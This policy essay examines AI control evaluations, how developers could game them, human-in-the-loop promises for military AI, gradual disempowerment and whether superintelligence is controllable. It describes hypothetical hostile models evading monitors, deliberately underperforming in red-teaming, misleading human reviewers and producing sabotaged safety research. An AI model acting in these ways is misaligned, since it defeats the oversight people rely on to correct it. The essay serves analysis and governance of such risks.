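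A control evaluation could help show that a model had reached one of these tiers, because a monitor that kept missing the red team's attempts would be direct evidence that it had. The evaluation would be less useful for justifying what the company did next. By definition, OpenAI could not base its case for a Tier 3 model on monitoring, so it would have to rely on isolating the model or on evidence that the model was aligned.

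OpenAI's internal policy was less developed on this point. In April 2025 the company listed "Undermining Safeguards" as a research category (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It was still working on threat models and tests for it, so the policy's firm requirements for safeguards did not yet apply.

Anthropic once promised something closer to a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Control evaluations would have been natural evidence that the risks had been reduced. But Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and even before then the commitment let the company decide what "acceptable" meant.

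### The objection that developers set their own test

A developer can influence the result of a control evaluation at almost every point. It chooses the red team, decides what counts as harm and sets the score the safeguards must reach. CSET warns that commercial interests could easily make companies with this much discretion less cautious.

The company could mislead the regulator without falsifying any results. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of attempts on average, and it runs five exercises of 100 attempts each. There is about a 47% chance that the safeguards will stop 98 or more attempts in at least one exercise. The company could then treat the other four exercises as practice and report only the best one.

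The EU Code addresses this in part by requiring outside evaluators as well as internal ones. The company must give them enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases, and adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safety measures. A company may do without outside evaluators only if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. OpenAI, by contrast, writes in its framework only that it "may" seek input from independent evaluators and other experts.

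An outside evaluator who visits for a month may never learn about the four exercises that went badly. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for longer, would be more likely to find out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

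Keeping embedded evaluators independent will not be easy. Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A government or a common fund could pay embedded evaluators' salaries, but the evaluators will probably still need the developer's permission to use its systems.

Shared standards would make it harder for a company to choose an easy test. They would also help regulators compare one company's 98% with another's. In September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards defining high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. But if the companies write the standards themselves, they could still choose easy tests as a group.

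None of these measures determines how much risk is acceptable. An outside evaluator can check whether the safeguards stop 98% of attempts, but has no special authority to decide what risk other people should bear. The public may not see what the company decided because, according to CSET, developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only under limited conditions.

A legislature or regulator could set the limit instead. Suppose it allowed each developer at most a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. If a model made 50 attempts a year and any success would be catastrophic, the safeguards could miss only about two attempts in a million. A red team would need to make roughly 1.5 million attempts without a success to show that, so a control evaluation alone could not realistically be enough. The developer would also have to show that the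 model would make far fewer attempts, or that most successful ones could not lead to a catastrophe.

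## Does the research help with promises that a human will decide?

Even a safeguard that never failed would not be enough to keep a promise that a person will make the decision. The most recent such promise came from a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

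### What did the presidents promise?

Bessent described the agreement in more than one way, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first gave the broadest version, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

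These versions differ greatly in practice. A strike on a single truck is a military decision but hardly a major operation. If a general approves an offensive and an AI system then picks 5,000 targets, the narrowest version still holds because a person was involved in launching the operation. Bessent did not explain what "involved" means either. In his broadest version, the AI makes the decision and people only take part, which an officer could arguably do by switching the system on.

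Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentions it. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account doesn't mention military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but for now the public evidence is an interview with Bessent, an American minister.

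The understanding that Xi reached with Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024 covers far less, but it has an official text. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China’s Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the same words in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). China's formal readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed", a difference that probably means nothing.

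The sentence does not mention AI, and the word "maintain" suggests that neither country had to change anything. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he calls the statement a basic principle to build on and the first of its kind between the two countries. China had declined to join an earlier text from Seoul on AI in nuclear launches, but when a reporter asked whether its position had changed, Sullivan would not explain. He also said he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

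The Lima text doesn't specify which human must have control, and it doesn't cover what happens before the decision. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so an AI system could take over his job without breaking the Lima promise. A leader with a few minutes to act on its warning would still make the decision.

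### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons wanted more than for a human to be present. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, began to call for "meaningful human control", and diplomats and philosophers took up the phrase. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven worked out what such control requires. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if those actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. From this they set two necessary conditions for human control of machines.

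One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks in a valley, and refugees then drive into the valley. The commander has a strong moral reason not to kill them, so the weapon must not fire.

The other condition, tracing, requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and to see that others may hold them responsible. The condition is not met if the commander never learned that the weapon confuses tractors with tanks and the manufacturer assumed that the commander would check.

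Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A person who approves each shot may still lack meaningful control, for example if they know nothing about the target except what the weapon's screen shows. Bessent's promise, by contrast, requires a human to be involved but not to understand anything.

Tracking is close to alignment because it requires the machine to respond to the right reasons. A control researcher could reply that a hostile model and the checks around it might together respond to people's reasons well enough. But control evaluations have no counterpart to tracing, so the safeguards can pass every test even if nobody is answerable for what the model does.

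### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have argued about human control of weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Once somebody activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack a target without further approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activated it may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

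In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a possible international instrument. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented them at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict.

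Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is not binding and that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement. Human Rights Watch complains in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that states including the United States and Russia weakened the text at the end. The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Those cuts are serious for anyone who wants tracing, because a commander can hardly answer for a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict or reconstruct.

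States also disagree about whether the requirement is new. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved this idea from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, which made it look like a new duty. Before the group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase. Russia wants to leave the forms and methods of control to each state.

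Both the chair and the Turkish delegate spoke of "control and human judgment". Because "human" modifies only "judgment" in that phrase, a government could argue that the control may be automatic. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, describes the requirement as "human control and judgment".

The chair was more precise about what counts as a human choice of target. A weapon may fall outside the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon if the people planning the attack have picked out the particular formation it engages. The description covers the weapon if they have named only a category of target and the system determines which objects in that category to attack. This distinction is more useful than Bessent's "involved" because an investigator could establish from the orders who chose what.

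The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen meeting. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether that instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. In a working paper, ICRC (2026) had proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a ban would apply however well a government supervised the weapons.

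### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, but its Article 14 is far more detailed about the human role than anything the presidents agreed. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to override or stop the system, understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

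Article 14 mostly gives people the ability to intervene, not the duty to decide each case. As far as this article is concerned, a company could let its system reject 500 applicants without anyone reading their applications, provided a competent person was monitoring it and could have overruled it. (EU data-protection law separately limits fully automated decisions of this kind.)

The exception is a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows governments to waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is the closest Article 14 comes to promising that a human will decide.

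### Obedient machines and hostile ones

Suppose a targeting system proposes 300 strikes a day, never acts against its commanders' intentions and never misidentifies a target. A control researcher would find no misbehavior to catch. But if the commanders let the system fire by itself, they have broken the promise that a human will decide, and nobody may have weighed whether each strike justified the deaths it caused.

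Now suppose the commanders suspect the system might work against them, so they put it under a control protocol. A weaker model scores the proposals and sends the six most suspicious to an officer, while the other 294 go ahead. With a good monitor, this might contain a hostile system better than one tired officer reading everything. But machines alone have cleared 98% of the strikes. A control protocol is partly a way to use less human attention, but a government that promises a human will decide has to give that attention to every strike.

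If the commanders instead have the officer decide all 300 cases in an eight-hour shift, each one gets 96 seconds.

### When is the human a formality?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the officer's problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and similar systems. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then leave a person to watch the automation. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People's skills also fade when they no longer do the task themselves.

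Bainbridge also found a deeper difficulty. Engineers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can, so the person cannot check in real time whether the computer is deciding correctly and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. The officer with 96 seconds is in that position, and most of what the officer knows about a target comes from the system that proposed it.

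Lawmakers often make this worse by failing to say what the person is supposed to do. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identify several possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over when the machine fails, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down and taking the blame. Each role needs a different design. For example, a person who corrects errors needs expertise and time, which a person who is there only to take the blame does not.

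Manheim and Homewood's worry about reviewers who merely tick a box applies especially in war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody clearly defines which decisions must stay with people. He also said that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. An army that buys a system for its speed will be reluctant to slow it down with human review.

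None of these writers shows that a human role has to be ineffective. Bainbridge recommended remedies, including better displays and regular practice on simulators. Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to choose a role for the human, then regulate the person and machine as one system so that the person can fulfill that role. At airports, for example, software sometimes inserts images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags, which keeps screeners alert and lets managers measure how many of the fake weapons they catch.

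A targeting cell could similarly give officers evidence from a source that the AI does not control, and have them write down their own assessment before they see the AI's recommendation. If a proper decision takes ten minutes, one officer can make 48 in an eight-hour shift, so 300 proposals need seven officers. Most armies could provide that many. The delay is a harder problem, because adding staff would not create ten minutes to decide how to respond to an incoming missile. Good design can make the human role real when a decision can wait, but much less so when AI is used precisely because there is no time to wait.

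### Testing people against a deceptive adviser

Even a well-designed role for the person who decides usually assumes that the AI is not trying to mislead them. Control researchers can test that assumption by having a red team play the AI adviser and measuring how often it gets a competent person to approve something they would otherwise have rejected.

Suppose officers in an exercise review 200 strike recommendations, 180 of them sound and 20 misleading. They reject 12 of the misleading ones and 18 of the sound ones. They approve the other 170, eight of which are wrong, so their review cuts the share of wrong strikes from 10% to just under 5%.

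A cut by half is a decent result against random errors. But a hostile adviser could learn which eight errors had worked and offer only that kind, and the officers' approval would then protect nobody. The officers' score has the same weakness as a trusted monitor's record on ordinary bad code.

The exercise also needs a second group of officers, who judge the same 20 misleading cases from the raw evidence without an adviser. If they get one wrong and the advised officers get eight wrong, the adviser probably caused about seven wrong strikes, all of which a human approved. A rule that only requires a human signature would not reveal this. Even if the adviser were not misaligned, but an enemy had tampered with it or its training had rewarded it for sounding certain, the exercise would still measure how easily it could mislead officers.

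Such a test would also help with accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) notes with approval that a draft discussed by states in March recognised that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but it could still pass to the wrong person. If the test shows that officers usually fail to spot a misleading recommendation, it is unfair to hold them solely responsible for approving one, and the commander who gave them the adviser despite that result bears more responsibility. In civilian use, a provider could offer results from a similar test as evidence that people can "effectively" oversee its system, as Article 14 requires.

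The test cannot settle who ought to decide, or whether a machine should propose targets. Its results also apply only to people like those who took part. Under the Lima promise, the person whose judgement matters most may be a head of state with a few minutes to act, and an exercise with staff officers is weak evidence of how well that person would do.

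## Could every model be controlled and humanity still lose control?

Even if officers learned to catch every misleading adviser and every developer's safeguards held against the best red teams, governments could still fail to meet their broadest promise, that humanity will keep power over its own future. People might hand so many decisions to obedient systems that their own wishes stopped mattering. Companies might build a system too capable for any safeguard to contain. Or a handful of companies might have perfect control of their models, with no one able to control what those companies do.

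### Losing control to AI that works as intended

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they cannot neglect them for long. The second reason may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI systems take over enough of these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and people lose much of the leverage behind their votes and strikes.

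Humanity could lose control through competition, without any AI system rebelling. A firm that requires human approval for each investment loses business to a firm that doesn't, and a government that relies on human planners worries about a rival that has stopped using them.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed around 60% for more than a century. The economy is mostly people making things for other people. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and wage-earners have less influence over what gets made. In the milder version of the scenario, people live well on dividends or state payments while a growing share of output goes to AI operations, and ordinary statistics would show a boom. In the harsher version, competition from those operations drives up land and energy prices until people can't afford some necessities.

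In culture, the safeguard has been that ideas needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on material could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, the volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same persona with little prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

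States have offered schooling, votes and rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Citizens also rely on police and soldiers to refuse some orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems would appeal to governments because, "if successfully controlled", they would not build rival power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. A perfectly controlled AI would also obey the order to fire. Better control research could therefore speed up citizens' loss of power by making it safer for governments to do without them.

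The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but this economic remedy would put more strain on politics because people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

A forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, makes the best case against this argument. If human labour becomes worthless, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned. Wealthy humans would still decide which films and ideas found a market. It is hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, would lose power by accident when truthful AI advisers could warn them. The post concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or leave power with a small human elite. It guesses that the total disempowerment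 of humanity by aligned AI is ten times less likely than either.

A reply, *Also very rough response*, says that much depends on what "aligned" means. Its author thinks everyone could still lose power if an aligned model is one that does what its developer wants and approves. Ownership does not guarantee keeping power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

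Competition could also leave company directors without real control. Suppose two firms let AI run their trading, and one requires its directors to understand every large deal first. If that takes two days and prices move within an hour, the cautious firm loses. The other firm's directors keep their titles and votes but no longer decide anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this outcome for society as a whole, with people keeping formal authority after they have lost effective influence.

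The forum post argues persuasively that some people would probably keep real power. But that should do little to reassure people who have heard a government promise human control. If a few hundred owners and officials directed the machines that ran everything else, humans would literally control AI, but nearly everybody would have lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that the number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people, which the official promises don't specify either.

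The forum post also objects that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That is fair, and delegation alone is not a loss of control, because people often delegate while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules or the delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

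In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that every feedback loop in their account makes things worse. In the history of technology, people organise, resist and change course. He expects the same with AI, so the trend could branch, reverse or stop suddenly. The campaigns to ban superintelligence in the autumn of 2026 look much like the opposition he has in mind.

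His objection is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as the default outcome, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down protests before they had any effect. People would also have to notice that they were losing control in time to resist. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control might go undetected until people had already ceded authority.

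### Why would testing each model miss it?

A control evaluation counts the harmful acts that get past the safeguards. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such acts, because each purchase, hiring decision and new regulation was something somebody wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the result of many agents' actions, with no single agent causing a defining event.

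Suppose that each year, every organisation in a country hands AI a tenth of the decisions its people still make. After ten years, people would make about 35% of the decisions they used to make, and after 20 years about 12%. A red team could examine the model at any of these organisations in any year and correctly report that it had sabotaged nothing.

Studying users as well as models would help only partly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's real use of language models. It notes that someone can see the world accurately, know what matters to them and act on it, yet live in circumstances that don't match their values. It treats the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as a more permanent and structural problem than the one it studies.

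Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring whole societies. They would track AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. They would also track who creates popular culture, how complex legislation has become, and whether democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

The last of these comes closest to measuring control. AI's share of GDP could rise simply because AI is useful, and Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence as an unsolved research question. A government could start by measuring something more modest, such as how often a court ruling or an election changes what an AI-run service does, and how long the country could manage if that service stopped. It could test the second by practising without the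 service, as a hospital might practise without its scheduling agent.

Measuring gradual disempowerment would not stop it, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would. They expect laws that require human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value such a law sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it.

### Can anyone control a superintelligence?

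In a January 2024 essay, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that developers could probably control the first models able to transform research. They did not expect control to remain feasible for models vastly more capable than people.

A safeguard might be strong enough to contain a superintelligence without anyone being able to show this beforehand. A human red team cannot stand in for a model that is better than people at everything, including red-teaming, and a second model of the same kind might deliberately not try its hardest.

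Others think no safeguard would be strong enough. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to the people who built them. Andrea Miotti heads ControlAI, a campaign group that considers superintelligence uncontrollable. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

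Humanity might lose control even if every model were controlled, simply because AI systems could work faster than people can check. Suppose a system does a month of human work, about 160 hours, in one hour, and checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it. Sixteen people would have to review its output for every hour it ran. That is feasible for one copy, but a million copies would need 16 million reviewers, and extra reviewers wouldn't help if none of them understood the work.

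Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the argument new prominence on 22 November 2026. In an essay quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly improves itself, or over an AI 1,000 times smarter and more capable than people in every field. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that controlling such an AI would be nearly impossible, which is stronger than what he wrote. He also wrote that a future with more human agency is possible if the industry leaves its "default path".

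Wang's claim is striking because he is an executive whose company is trying to build such systems, but it isn't proof. He doesn't say how "1,000 times smarter" would be measured, and his claim is only about "unconstrained" AI, so it doesn't cover systems that people have managed to constrain.

The event behind his essay suggests one exception. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang was implicitly reacting to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. The claim was still unverified. But if someone writes such a proof in a form that software can check line by line, readers don't have to trust the author, however clever or devious. Very few government decisions can be checked this way. The claim that "superintelligence cannot be controlled" is therefore probably too broad for every conceivable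 use, but it is quite plausible for an agent that acts freely in the world, the kind companies most want to sell.

Control researchers can reply that they only need to control the models that come before superintelligence, for long enough to get useful safety research out of them, including research on how to align their successors. This is a good reply if developers use that time well. If they put 90% of a controlled model's work into building the next model, every month of safety research comes with nine months of work towards a system that may be impossible to control. Safety research is also hard to check, so a hostile model might produce work that looks promising but leads nowhere.

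The plan also requires developers to stop before their safeguards become too weak. A control protocol cannot make them stop, so somebody needs the authority to make them.

### The White House accord

In the United States, that decision still rests largely with the companies. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. It is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of it.

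The signatories promise "robust internal controls", another use of the word. In accounting, internal controls are a company's procedures for preventing fraud and error in its own books. Here their purpose is to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and to ensure that it does not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Companies could use a control protocol for this, but the wording does not require companies to plan for a hostile model.

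Each company also promises to have an internal team check that the controls work, to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it installed a monitor meant to catch half of all harmful acts, and the monitor caught half, an auditor could honestly approve it.

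Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. None of the accord's four layers lets a public body delay or stop a model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". If the companies keep their word, they may control their models better, but the public will have no more control over the companies than existing law, such as California's, already gives it.

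The accord does say it "may make sense" to turn these steps into laws later. The next official document may be a report on AI's risks and opportunities by a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump announced the body on 4 October and it has 120 days to deliver its report, which is therefore due in early February 2027.

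### Pacing or prohibition?

Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, but earlier that month he had called for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, he wanted the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and he wanted global cooperation. No company can do either alone. Governments would at least have to let rivals agree to slow down, which could otherwise look like a cartel, and persuade other countries to do the same.

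According to Wang, Mark Zuckerberg wants a different kind of restraint, in which every laboratory uses the vast majority of its computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. That could also slow frontier AI development, but nobody outside the companies could enforce it.

Supporters of prohibition want governments to forbid the most dangerous systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". The statement has no legal force, but in September 2026 the idea appeared in bills in the UK and the United States.

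Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The newspaper said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Two months later, after Wang's essay, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

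The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* may be too broad for its purpose. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably qualify, in which case a bill meant to ban a future technology would also take existing products off the market. The Los Angeles Times report says only "exceeds", which is a somewhat higher bar. The Trump administration adds to the confusion by calling all AI "super intelligence", so an official who praises American super intelligence may be talking about a chatbot.

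The definition also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Gradual disempowerment does not require a plan. If many modestly capable systems together disempowered humanity just by doing their jobs, this part of the definition would not cover them.

All three approaches need some version of control. The accord assumes that companies can achieve it. Amodei's proposals would give researchers more time to work out how, and the October 2025 statement would require them to show that they had succeeded before development went ahead. The Sanders–Casar bill, as its sponsors summarise it, has no provision for going ahead on such evidence, so Congress would have to change the law however good the evidence became.

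### What would show that superintelligence is controllable?

The October 2025 statement doesn't define "controllably". At a minimum, it should mean that people can correct or stop the system even if it resists, which is the research meaning applied to a much stronger adversary. Nobody can test that directly before the system exists, and building it to run the test would defeat the purpose of the proposed ban.

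Scientists would therefore have to rely on evidence from weaker systems. Control researchers could pair each new model with monitors of known, lower ability and measure how quickly the safeguards weaken as the gap grows. If the monitors missed 2% of harmful attempts in one generation and that share doubled with each new generation, they would miss 64% five generations later. That result would be strong evidence that this method could not make superintelligence controllable.

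A good result would prove less, because even if the miss rate stayed at 2% for five generations, the sixth model might find a kind of attack that no earlier model or red team had thought of. To show that the statement's condition had been met, researchers would need a theory of why the safeguards should hold, and the theory would have to correctly predict the test results for several new models in advance. They would probably also need direct evidence that the model's goals were acceptable, which control research deliberately does without. Control research can therefore more easily show that the condition has not been met than that it has.

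If "controllably" also means that the public keeps its power over the system's owners, the scientists who have to agree must include some who study governments and economies. They would want to know who could order the owners to switch the system off and whether the country could still feed its people afterward.
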